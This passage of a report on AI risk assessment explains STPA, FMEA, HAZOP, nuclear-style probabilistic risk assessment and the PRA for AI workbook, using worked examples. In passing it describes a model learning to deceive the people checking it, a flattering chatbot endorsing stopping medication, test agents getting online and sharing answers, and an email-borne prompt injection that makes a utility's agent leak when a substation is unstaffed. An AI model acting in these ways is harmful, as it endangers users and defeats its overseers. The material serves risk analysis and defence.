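To build a scenario, Klein and colleagues first ask whether the feedback was right. If it was, they need to explain why the team did nothing. At Google, one possible explanation was that two teams shared the job of responding to alerts and each expected the other to do it. At the chatbot company, the safety staff might read the complaints and assume that the release team had seen them too, while the release team waits for the safety staff to ask for a rollback.

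Now suppose the feedback is misleading. The update has made the model more flattering. When people ask whether they can stop their medication, it tells them they know their own body best, and they give the answer a thumbs-up. The team's screen shows the highest approval in months, so nobody sees a reason to act.

The company can deal with the confusion over responsibility by naming one person who decides, but the misleading approval figures call for a separate measure of how often the model gives dangerous advice.

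#### Why the rollback might stop halfway

The release team starts the rollback on a Friday evening. When 40% of users have the old version again, an engineer in another department freezes all software changes because of an unrelated fault. The team's screen still shows "rollback in progress", so they go home, and 60% of users keep the dangerous model all weekend. The company could prevent this by exempting rollbacks from the freeze and by displaying what share of users has each version.

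Klein and colleagues describe this kind of emergency stop in one of their scenarios. In another, the rollback reaches the servers but the old version cannot start, because engineers have shut down a service that only the old version needed.

Testing the model would reveal none of these problems, because they lie in who is watching the model and what those people can see. The company might find them through a rehearsal, by planting a harmless fault in an update on a test system and timing how long the team takes to remove it.

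### What "complete" means

Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe command "provably complete". The logic is reasonable, since a command is either given or not given, and a given command can be unsafe only in itself, in its timing or in how long it lasts. But the proof covers only the types. Analysts still have to identify every command, the circumstances that make it dangerous and how those circumstances could arise. Their handbook's example about aircraft brakes gives an incomplete list, ending in "Etc.", of reasons the braking computer might not detect that the plane has landed, including a wet runway, a crosswind and failed sensors.

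The drawing also limits what analysts see. Leveson and Thomas advise them to include the parts that the designers have some control over. For the electricity company, this boundary would leave out the neighbouring companies whose agents choose the same weekend in April for maintenance. An analyst working for the regional grid operator would draw a wider boundary and might well find the problem. Leveson and Thomas also acknowledge that these diagrams do not usually show which parts are next to each other or how a fire would spread between them.

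*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) has since proposed a more formal way of writing scenarios, to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers check a set of scenarios for gaps. This is a sensible improvement, and it also suggests that analysts following the original method had been leaving gaps.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson writes in the handbook that in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the scenarios that older methods found and many that they missed, with much less time and money. In one of these comparisons, summarised by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Leveson and her colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared the results with those of the aviation industry's recommended process. STPA found hazards that the process had left out, especially ones involving software and people. But the people doing the comparison had invented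 STPA and knew better than anyone how to get good results from it.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, of the University of Stuttgart, ran a controlled experiment with 21 students, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. They randomly divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its causes. They applied each method to a different system: train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. This produced nine reports, one for each combination of method and system. For each method, the students had two hours of training and up to two hours to list software safety requirements.

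| Average for each method | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements, and its lead over both other methods was statistically significant. It also took the longest, contrary to Leveson's claim about cost, though experienced analysts might be quicker. The extra time does not explain the whole lead, because STPA's share of requirements per minute was still about 10% higher than FMEA's.

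The experiment provides less support for the claim that STPA finds everything the other methods find. The three shares of requirements add up to 100%, so they show how much each method contributed to the total but not how far the lists overlapped. Two methods that produced ten requirements each could have found the same ten or twenty different ones. On average, an STPA report covered 70% of the types found in the study, so it usually missed some, though some of the missing types may not have mattered for the system in question.

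The study was also small, with only three reports per method. The researchers counted requirements without judging their importance, and a long list of minor points may be worth less than one serious warning. The study was about software, where STPA's supporters expect it to do best. Most importantly, nobody knew the true number of hazards in the three systems, so the results cannot show how many hazards all three methods missed.

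A better test would use a system with known faults that the analysts had not heard about. Leveson says that in some comparisons analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and that only STPA found the cause. This is stronger evidence than a count because the accident provides an answer to check against, although a method that finds the cause of one accident may still miss the causes of others.

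### STPA at Google

Google's experience with STPA, which it began using in 2020, is useful because it involves large software systems and working engineers. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes an early pilot by Falzone and Thomas in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose discovery would probably have prevented at least four incidents. Google reported in 2024 that it had since found hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems, and that each analysis took only weeks of engineers' time.

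An outage at Google in 2021 illustrates what STPA can find. Google limits how much computing each of its internal services can use, and a program automatically lowers the limit for any service that consistently uses less. That year, the program received figures that greatly understated how much an important service was using, so it calculated a new limit that was far too low. The system waited several weeks before applying the change so that somebody could object, but it sent no notice that the change was coming. When the lower limit took effect, there was a major outage.

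Engineers had looked closely at whether the program calculated limits correctly, which it did, but less closely at where the figures it used came from. Google found the same pattern in other systems, where engineers often understood the commands better than the feedback.

Klein and colleagues describe a similar flaw in a design for Google Maps. A system received regular lists of closed roads, compared each list with the previous one, and sent only the changes to the map. Suppose 25th Street appeared on Tuesday's list and the instruction to close it got lost. On Wednesday, the street would be on both lists, so the system would find no change and send nothing. The map would keep directing drivers to a closed road, even though every component would have worked as designed. The engineers solved the problem by having the system check the map itself. The analysis took 26 hours of engineers' time.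 Klein and colleagues estimate that finding the flaw later would have meant months of lost time.

These are the company's own accounts, and there was no comparison group. Good engineers who spent the same 26 hours on an ordinary design review might also have noticed that the system never checked the map. Many of the hundreds of scenarios would never have happened, so their number doesn't measure how many outages were prevented. The explanation of the 2021 outage also benefits from hindsight. Still, the flaws are real, and STPA's questions about feedback should reveal flaws of this kind.

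When Google began training staff in STPA in 2021, trainees found stories about crashed spacecraft interesting but did not see how they applied to software. According to Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the company is now adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software.

### What the Reactor Safety Study foresaw

The best-known test of a systematic search came from nuclear power. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which tried to trace the important ways a nuclear plant could have a serious accident and estimate their probability. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, examined two plants using both fault trees and event trees. An event tree works forwards from a first fault to its possible outcomes.

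Regulators had concentrated on one dramatic accident, the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. Rasmussen's team found that smaller leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. Systematic risk identification succeeded here in drawing attention to dangers that looked less alarming but were more likely.

In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method but criticised how the team had used it. The group could not tell whether the study's estimate of the chance of a core melting was too high or too low, but was sure the team had understated the uncertainty. It also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study suggested. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had disabled many safety systems at once, after a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to electrical cables.

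The Lewis group also argued that nobody can prove that a set of event trees and fault trees is complete, and that analysts should instead try to show that whatever they have left out adds little to the risk. The group complained that regulators and researchers had still not given small leaks and human error the priority that the study's findings called for.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought this meant it was closed. Other instrument readings led the operators to think there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor's core melted.

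Rasmussen's team had foreseen only part of this. They had identified small leaks and human error as important, and Three Mile Island involved both. But neither of the plants they examined had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor like Three Mile Island's, and they had not traced how a misleading light could lead trained operators to turn down a safety system that was working. Someone looking for the warning in 1979 could find it in the study, as one possibility among many.

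Better follow-up might have helped more than a longer list, as the Lewis group had said only months earlier. OpenAI had a similar problem before the Hugging Face breach, when an early warning did not reach the leaders who restarted the tests.

### How far this carries over to AI

Rasmussen's team could at least work from drawings, because people had designed every pump and valve in the plant for a known purpose. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) explains that an AI model has no full blueprint. Its inner workings come from fitting a huge number of values to data, not from assembling parts that developers designed and understand separately.

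This is a serious problem for FMEA, which needs a list of parts. Analysts can still apply it to the system around the model, including the filters, the monitoring and the internet connection, and doing so might well have caught the faulty isolation in Irregular's tests. But the model itself becomes a single part that can fail in an unknown number of ways. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the part is the training meant to keep a model's goals in line with its developer's, and the failure is that the model learns to deceive the people checking it. The example is reasonable, but researchers had worried about deception for years before anyone could enter it in an FMEA table. Analysts can use FMEA to follow up such an idea, but they have to get the idea from somewhere else.

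HAZOP depends on knowing what a system is supposed to do. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot say this in much detail, because customers will use it for tasks as different as preparing tax returns, writing love letters and managing power grids. Ziosi and colleagues write that such systems strain methods developed for bounded, predictable ones. The electricity company knows what it wants its agent to do, so it can ask what guide words such as "late" or "other than" would mean for that task. HAZOP may therefore be more useful to the organisations that deploy AI than to the developers.

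STPA probably carries over best, because it can treat the model as one controller or controlled process among several. Touzet and colleagues sketch an example in which an automated filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory procedure while the human who could overrule it responds too late. Analysts can study that failure without knowing how the model works inside. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), by Rismani and colleagues, applied STPA to three kinds of machine-learning system, from simple linear regression to generative AI, and found that its main steps worked with some adaptation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues for using it on the most capable systems. Case studies like these mainly provide evidence that analysts can apply a method to AI, which is easier to show than that the method finds most of the dangers.

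These methods are also harder to apply to AI agents. An aircraft's braking computer has a short list of commands, but an agent that can write and run its own programs can do almost anything a computer can, so analysts have to group its actions into broad types such as "sends a message" or "changes a file". An agent may also create connections that are missing from the analysts' diagram. Before the Hugging Face breach, a diagram of OpenAI's tests would have shown most of the agents working separately, with no message board between them. An analyst might have found the danger by asking whether the agents could communicate, but nothing in the diagram would have prompted that question.

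Even an imperfect search for hazards could improve on current practice. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, write that people who build products with machine learning seldom try to anticipate hazards. A team that has never asked who can switch its model off, and what that person can see, may learn a lot by spending an afternoon on those questions.

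The team may then wrongly believe it has finished. In a 2023 review of such techniques, summarised by Ziosi and colleagues, Koessler and Schuett recommend taxonomies, or organised lists of risk types, because they reduce blind spots and give people a shared picture of the dangers. But they warn that a taxonomy can seem complete when it isn't if there is little data to check it against. They think the fishbone diagram, in which assessors work back from a harm to its possible causes, is useful where much is uncertain but poorly suited to dangers that reinforce themselves, such as competition between developers.

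The same warning applies to a HAZOP table with every box filled in. A full table shows that the team considered each guideword for each step it listed, but not whether the list was missing any steps. Assessors can reduce this problem by recording what they left out as well as what they found. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to write down any losses they deliberately excluded, so that a reviewer who disagrees can object before the system goes into use.

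## How does probabilistic risk assessment for AI search for pathways to harm?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a way to work out what can go wrong with a system, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Apostolakis defines it this way in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* for systems such as nuclear plants and the International Space Station, where engineers can look for weak points on a drawing. An AI model has no such drawing, so Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues give assessors a taxonomy of what an AI system might be able to do, know and reach, and what it might damage. For each entry, assessors write scenarios that end in harm and assign each scenario a severity band and a likelihood band.

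The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a non-profit project, created the framework and describes it in PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*. Assessors carry it out in a spreadsheet called a workbook. Its search for pathways to harm is much wider than what most company safety frameworks promise, but nobody appears to have published results from using it on a real AI system.

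### The taxonomy

PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* has four categories, which it divides into ten groups and 61 aspects. *Capabilities* include planning and using software tools. *Domain knowledge* is expertise, for instance in biology, that could help someone cause harm. *Affordances* include who can reach the system, which tools it has, and how fast and widely it operates. *Impact domains* are the areas where damage occurs.

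| Category | Groups | Number of aspects | Examples of aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Reasoning, agency, general knowledge structure, environment interaction, richness of engagement | 32 | Moral reasoning, situational awareness |
| Domain knowledge | High-risk knowledge | 5 | Life and environmental sciences |
| Affordances | Operational affordances | 6 | Access control, speed and scale |
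| Impact domains | Individuals, society, biosphere | 18 | Privacy, infrastructure, ecosystems |

Below the aspects are two more levels, which makes five in all. The case of the electricity companies whose AI agents all chose the same April weekend for maintenance could fit in like this:

1. Category: affordances
2. Group: operational affordances
3. Aspect: speed and scale
4. Hazard cluster: many copies of a system make the same decision
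5. Hazard: agents at neighbouring companies take equipment out of service at the same time

The first three entries are in the published taxonomy, and the last two are invented for this example. Assessors have to invent many entries themselves, because Wisakanto and colleagues give only illustrative examples at the two lowest levels. They suggest looking for more in sources such as databases of AI incidents and catalogues of hacking techniques. For example, a catalogue entry on phishing might lead an assessor to add a hazard about AI-written messages that exploit a model's knowledge of psychology.

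The upper levels are based on what any intelligent system needs to perceive, process and affect its surroundings. Categories are allowed to overlap so that a hazard missed under one may turn up under another.

More than half of the aspects are capabilities and only six are affordances, so an assessor who gave every aspect equal time would spend about five times as long on what the model can do as on the conditions in which it operates. There is also no category for propensities. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was a propensity, and none of the 43 aspects of the system itself is an obvious place to record it. An assessor could still identify it by starting from the entry for psychological harm to individuals.

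### Three ways to search

Wisakanto and colleagues call their main technique *bottleneck analysis*. Assessors take one aspect, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, and leave everything else unchanged. They then ask what harm has become possible, aiming to find the point at which a small increase in that aspect creates a new kind of danger.

Assessors at a single electricity company could easily miss the April weekend. If they raised the speed and scale aspect to its plausible maximum, with the same model in use at every company in the region, they would come to it almost directly, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

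Assessors treat impact domains in a similar way. For example, they might consider how the most capable plausible version of the system could exploit weaknesses in how a society works out what is true. If public trust fell a little further, an unchanged model might become much more effective at spreading propaganda.

Assessors use scales from 1 to 9 to judge how far an aspect could go. On the scale for how well a system models the world, a system at level 3 can accurately predict the direct results of its own outputs, and one at level 5 can explore alternatives and long-term effects. Testers could check for both abilities. Level 8 involves "transcendent or alternate planes of existence", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a model had reached it.

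The next technique is to look separately for harms of competence and harms of incompetence, a distinction introduced earlier with the agent at the electricity company. The workbook gives examples of both at each level of severity. For reasoning, a minor harm of competence is a clever new scam that steals about $20 million, and a minor harm of incompetence is a system that gets stuck in outdated reasoning while people rely on it. Assessors who don't look for the two separately may pay too little attention to harms of competence.

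Some of the worst pathways combine a strong capability with a weakness. In the April case, each agent is very good at finding a cheap, mild weekend but bad at considering what its neighbours will do. If the agents were worse at finding such weekends, their choices would be more scattered and the region would be safer.

Finally, assessors examine pairs of aspects, asking whether the two together create a new pathway, make an existing one worse, or change its nature. The ten groups form 45 pairs, which a team could examine in a few days, but the 61 aspects form 1,830. For combinations of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend collecting known and imagined threats instead of trying every combination. They give the example of a system that has strong logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network, and could plan attacks that would be impossible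 without all three.

### The six parts of a pathway

Once assessors have an idea, they turn it into a chain of causes. Wisakanto and colleagues divide a risk pathway into six elements.

| Element | What it means | The April weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | The feature of the system where the pathway starts | Speed and scale |
| Source aspect-adjacent hazard | The first danger that this feature creates | Agents with the same forecast choose the same dates |
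| Intermediate steps | What happens next | Companies book the work, and the grid operator approves it |
| Propagation operator | How the danger spreads or grows | Correlation between the agents' decisions |
| Terminal aspect-adjacent hazard | The weakness through which it does damage | Too little spare power when a plant fails |
| Terminal aspect | Where the harm occurs | Infrastructure, and people's health |

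The names are clumsy, but the structure is useful because each step is a separate claim that people can dispute or test, and a point where they can interrupt the chain. The grid operator, for example, could break it by refusing to approve all the work at once.

Assessors can build the chain from either end. In *forward chaining*, they start with the system and ask what could happen next, often using an event tree. In *backward chaining*, they start with the harm and ask what would have to be true for it to occur, as in a fault tree. For example, an assessor who started with a regional power cut would ask why there was too little power, then why so much equipment was out of service, and then why nobody had noticed the clash. These questions could lead the assessor to the agents without any knowledge of how the model works. An assessor working forward from the model's skills might never think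 about spare power.

#### How harm spreads

The workbook contains 26 propagation operators in seven categories. In *accumulation*, small harms add up to a large one. In *accrual*, an event unlikely in the short term becomes likely over time. If an accident has a one-in-1,000 chance each week, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.999^52, or about 5%. In *entrainment*, people come to depend on a system, as the dispatchers did when they stopped planning repairs by hand. In *disalignment*, an outsider removes a model's safeguards.

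Assessors can combine operators or apply a new one to an existing pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a medical system whose diagnoses are slightly biased against one group of patients. The errors accumulate, similar systems at other hospitals make the same ones, and doctors adapt their practice to the software. A fault that looked small at one hospital then damages the health of a whole population. Assessors who added entrainment to the April case would consider a scenario in which the companies no longer employ anyone who would question the agents' dates.

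The list mixes different kinds of operator. Accumulation and correlation describe how a danger grows, malfunction and targeted misuse describe how it starts, and "economic effect" describes what it damages. This hardly matters when the list is used to prompt brainstorming, but it would matter for calculating how much each operator increases a risk. Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to rely mostly on structured expert judgement for such steps.

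### Starting an assessment

Suppose the developer of the model behind these agents forms a team to assess it, and the team first picks one of 11 protocols. The quickest cover only the broad groups of aspects, while the deepest require the team to score every aspect, examine pairs of aspects and apply the propagation operators. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a middle option, AML-120, for standard assessments. It includes pairs but not operators, so a team that wants a prompt for correlated decisions needs the next protocol up, AML-121.

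The team then records which version of the model it is assessing, how much access it has, what safeguards it assumes, and the period its estimates cover (here, one year). It goes through the taxonomy and writes scenarios for each entry. The team never has time to develop every idea, so it chooses among them using an initial sense of severity, informed partly by well-known threats.

The search is still partly selective. A team that has read a great deal about biological weapons will probably write more scenarios about them, whichever row of the taxonomy it is working on. Unlike in selective testing, though, the team must also look at the other rows. No fixed number of scenarios counts as enough, so the team must write down why it thinks it has done enough before it moves on.

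### Estimating severity

The workbook has six levels of severity, with thresholds for deaths, financial damage, unemployment and several other kinds of harm.

| Level | Name | Deaths | Damage | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more | A plane crash |
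| 3 | Severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more | The Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more | The Second World War |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more | A third world war |

The thresholds for deaths come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If *F*(*k*) is the *k*th number in the sequence, the upper end of level *n* is:

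*F*(8) × *F*(9) × … × *F*(*n* + 7)

*F*(8) is 21, so level 1 ends at about 20 deaths. *F*(9) is 34, so level 2 ends at 21 × 34 = 714, which Wisakanto and colleagues round to 700. Multiplying 714 by *F*(10), which is 55, gives 39,270, or about 40,000. Higher bands are wider, which they justify on the grounds that harm can cascade through society. Wider bands also suit the greater uncertainty about large disasters, but nothing about AI accidents justifies choosing this particular sequence.

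A single power cut could do very different amounts of damage, so the team considers two outcomes of the April scenario. The milder outcome is a loss of at least $10 million (level 1), and the worse one is at least 20 deaths (level 2).

### Estimating likelihood

The team doesn't guess the probability of the whole story at once. It estimates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies. These numbers are invented for one region and one year:

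| Step | Chance, given the steps before | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most companies in the region let the agent choose maintenance dates | 1 in 2 | The developer's customer records |
| The agents choose the same weekend | 1 in 5 | A trial in which copies of the agent get the same forecast |
| The grid operator approves all the work | 1 in 50 | A conversation with one operator |
| A power plant fails that weekend and customers lose power | 1 in 10 | Records of past failures |
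| At least 20 people die | 1 in 10 | Studies of past power cuts |

The first four steps give a chance of ½ × ⅕ × 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 5,000, for the power cut. Including the deaths lowers it to one in 50,000. If the developer has customers in ten similar regions, the chance of such an event in at least one of them is roughly ten times higher, or about one in 500 for the power cut and one in 5,000 for the deaths.

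Each likelihood band covers a factor of ten. The workbook combines the band with the severity level to get a risk level from 0 to 9.

| Chance of the outcome | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Severity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
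| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Less than 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The power cut with a chance of one in 500 and severity 1 gets a 3. The rarer, deadlier version also gets a 3.

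Assessors can use test results to help estimate the probability of individual steps. If a red team got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor could treat that as partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to get past it, after considering how closely the test resembled a real attack. Evidence that a model lacks a necessary skill can justify a lower estimate, though the testers may have failed to bring the skill out.

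#### Writing down the assumptions

The team has to record its evidence, its assumptions, its possible biases, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. For the April weekend, its notes might include:

- Customer records show every company that uses the model. Some may buy it through another firm.
- The agents do not exchange plans. If they did, they might avoid the clash.
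- People at the grid operator review the maintenance plans. If the operator uses the same model to do this, it may find the same weekend reasonable.

The last assumption matters most. If the operator would approve the work one time in five instead of one in 50, both estimates rise by a factor of ten and both risk levels go from 3 to 4. The team now knows to ask the operator how often they would approve such work, and to test whether the model notices the clash when it reviews a set of plans written by other copies of itself.

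The best argument for using numbers is that reviewers can challenge them. Paté-Cornell (2025), a risk analyst, writes that ratings in words often mix facts with the raters' feelings and do not deal systematically with how risks depend on one another. "Unlikely" could mean one in five or one in 50, so a reviewer would struggle to dispute it. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* makes this argument from experience in nuclear power, where even imperfect estimates let reviewers criticise specific data and assumptions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace the qualitative thresholds in its policy with quantitative ones tied to risk.

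However, the quantitative analysis that Paté-Cornell recommends starts from a complete set of known failure classes. Nobody has such a set for AI, so the workbook's estimates apply only to the scenarios a team has written down.

### The report card

If members of the team disagree widely, they compare their reasons and revise their estimates. This adapts the Delphi technique, in which experts estimate independently, see one another's reasoning and estimate again. The team doesn't have to agree, and the final figure is the highest estimate that any member can still justify after the discussion.

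The workbook then produces a report card with the highest risk level in each of the ten groups. Separate columns show the results for single aspects, for pairs, and for pathways with propagation operators. Assessors can also sort scenarios by the kind of damage they do to society, and the April case would go under critical infrastructure failure. The workbook also produces a table with the number of scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and a log of every scenario with the reasoning behind it.

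Wisakanto and colleagues use the highest level because an average could hide one serious danger among many trivial ones. This makes sense, but if any other scenario about operational affordances gets a 4, the April weekend will appear only in the log and not on the card. The card also looks the same whether there is one scenario at level 4 or fifty.

Adding scenarios can raise a maximum but never lower it, so a developer that searches hard will tend to get a worse card than one that stops early, even if their models are equally dangerous. The card records which protocol each team used, so readers can avoid comparing a quick scan with a deep assessment. But two teams using the same protocol may still put in very different amounts of work.

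The highest severity level makes this problem worse. Any globally catastrophic scenario scores at least a 6 if its probability is above one in 100 million, while an accident that kills 700 people needs a probability of at least one in 100 to get the same score. These thresholds are consistent in terms of average deaths, because 500 million deaths at one in 100 million average five, and 700 deaths at one in 100 average seven. But nobody can reliably distinguish a probability of one in 50 million from one in 50 billion. A single speculative scenario in each group could put a 6 in every row and make a fairly safe system hard to tell from a dangerous one.

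The authors agree that people are bad at judging such low probabilities, but argue that for global catastrophes the size of the possible harm matters more than a precise estimate, and that waiting for precise data would mean ignoring serious risks. This is a good reason to investigate a scenario, but a weaker reason to let that scenario determine the headline number.

### Breadth, judgement and errors in the tables

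Covering 61 aspects leaves less time for each. An expert in biological weapons could spend months on a pathway that gets one row in the workbook, and would probably estimate its likelihood more accurately. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this trade-off, but they intend the framework to be used alongside detailed tests, whose results can improve the estimates. A developer with enough staff can avoid the trade-off by doing both. For one that has to choose, the better choice depends on whether the danger is more likely to come from a risk it already knows about or one it has never considered.

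PRA for AI also acknowledges that its categories and examples may anchor assessors, leading them to think of variations on those examples and overlook stranger possibilities. To counter this, it has assessors add hazards of their own and consult outside experts. Its *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* lists other weaknesses, including inconsistent probability estimates, the time and expertise required, and the chance that a new model will make an assessment out of date.

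Assessors' judgement affects nearly every number. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the results may not be perfectly reproducible, and that an assessor with the wrong incentives could seriously distort them. They argue that wide bands avoid false precision, and that written reasons let others challenge a bad estimate. But if a developer published the report card and kept the log private, readers couldn't challenge the estimates properly because they couldn't see the assumptions behind them.

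Assessors are supposed to calibrate their estimates against reference examples, and several of these are wrong in the paper:

- The table puts rolling a double six three times in a row between one in 100 and one in 1,000. The chance is (1/36)³, or about one in 47,000.
- It treats a straight flush in poker as more likely than four of a kind. A straight flush is much rarer.
- No band covers chances between one in 100 million and one in a trillion. The aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours falls into this gap.
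- Severity 4 starts at $40 billion, although the pattern in the other rows suggests $400 billion. Hurricane Katrina, an example of severity 3, did well over $40 billion of damage.
- Severity 5 requires only 15,000 people to be out of work for a year, compared with 12 million for severity 4.

These errors would be easy to correct and do not affect the search method. But they suggest that few people have used the tables seriously, since a team scoring a large financial loss or a large rise in unemployment would soon have noticed them.

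### What has not been published

Wisakanto and colleagues rate their probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) method against eight other ways of assessing AI, including benchmarks, audits and safety cases. PRA gets the top mark on seven of nine criteria, and no other method gets more than three. They chose the criteria and gave the marks themselves, so the comparison mostly shows what they were trying to achieve. They reasonably gave PRA the lowest mark for objectivity.

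Experts from established risk fields reviewed drafts of the framework. They liked the way it breaks scenarios into steps, works from both ends of a pathway and records uncertainty. They also recommended exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. Their feedback is useful for the design, but it doesn't show whether assessors find more dangers with the workbook than without it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi and colleagues, also criticizes current practice, but it isn't entirely independent support because two of its many authors, Anna Wisakanto and Richard Mallah, also helped write the framework.

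There appears to be no public assessment of any named AI system, although case studies were planned. The roadmap on PRA for AI still lists a detailed case study as upcoming. It lists the current version of the workbook as 0.9.1-alpha, from November 2024, and the next version, with more of the taxonomy filled in, as expected in June 2025. It also lists the scales for capabilities and domain knowledge as upcoming, although the paper describes them as part of the workbook.

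Two companion papers seem to be missing as well. *An Aspect-Oriented Taxonomy of AI Hazards* was to explain how the taxonomy was derived, and *Evaluating the Societal Threat Landscape* was to explain how harms spread through society. Without the first, outsiders cannot check why there are 32 capabilities and six affordances, or which alternatives were rejected.

Wisakanto and colleagues also report no measure of agreement between assessors. Two teams could disagree by a factor of ten on each of two steps in the same pathway, which would usually put their results about two risk levels apart. They could also identify different pathways. Discussion within a team brings its members' estimates closer together, but people can converge on a wrong answer, and a card that lists only the highest figure does not show how far apart the estimates were.

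The method would not be very hard to test. Two teams could assess the same system separately while a third group searched for hazards without the taxonomy for the same number of hours, and researchers could then compare the lists and the estimates. They could also give the teams a description of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests as they stood before July 2026, without saying what happened next, and see which teams listed the possibility that agents might get online and share their answers. The paper suggests this kind of check against past events, known as hindcasting, as future work. It would be hard to find assessors who had not heard about the Hugging Face breach, so a less famous incident might work better.

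## Can the probability and size of the harm be estimated?

The one-in-5,000 chance of a power cut on the April weekend came from multiplying four invented numbers. Researchers can get better numbers from past incidents, test results and structured interviews with experts, and have used them to estimate the yearly damage from cyberattacks in dollars. Such estimates can help a developer decide which safeguard to work on first, but they are much too uncertain to show that a system is safe.

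### Multiplying along a chain

An event tree splits into success and failure at each step after the first event. Take the thieves who hid an instruction in an email to learn when a substation would be unstaffed. Their message has to get past the spam filter, the agent has to obey it, the reply has to go out unnoticed, the site has to be empty, and the thieves have to get away. Suppose each step has a 50% chance of going their way. Half of all attempts end at the spam filter, a quarter end with the agent, and so on down the tree. The share that gets through all five steps is:

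0.5^5 ≈ 3.1%

Now suppose the thieves get an AI model that helps a little with every step and raises each chance to 60%. Their chance of completing all five steps is then 0.6^5, or 7.8%, about 2.5 times what it was. A tester who measured only one step would have seen an improvement of ten percentage points and might have thought it minor.

A *fault tree* works backwards from the loss. Where several things must all happen, analysts multiply their probabilities. Where any one of several things is enough, they work out the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from 1. Say the thieves could learn the dates from the agent (20%) or from a talkative employee (10%), and that they also need the alarm to fail (5%). The chance that they learn the dates is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%, and the chance of a theft is 0.28 × 0.05 = 1.4%. Fixing the agent completely would cut this to 0.5%, while halving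 the alarm's failure rate would cut it to 0.7%. If the two jobs cost the same, the company should start with the agent.

### When steps succeed or fail together

The figure of 3.1% assumes that the five steps are independent. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance of completing them is 50%, which is 16 times higher. A small improvement then has a much smaller proportional effect, because raising the chance of success at each step to 60% raises the total only to 60%.

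Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose assessors don't know whether a model is good at this kind of crime, and think it equally likely that its success rate is 90% at every step or 10% at every step. The average for each step is still 50%, but the chance of completing all five is (0.9^5 + 0.1^5) ÷ 2, or about 30%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the model is good at every step.

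AI capabilities tend to rise together. As Jackson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a model that is good at one part of a cyberattack is likely to be good at others. Yet most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent. Assessors who multiply average scores from separate tests will therefore tend to underestimate the chance that a model completes a long chain of steps. The same mistake makes a set of safeguards look more reliable than it is. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in 1,000 if they are independent, but one time in ten if the same trick defeats them all.

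Assessors can avoid the problem by estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded, as in the April case. Multiplying these estimates then gives the correct overall probability, however closely the steps are linked. But test results rarely provide such estimates.

### From a scenario to a dollar figure

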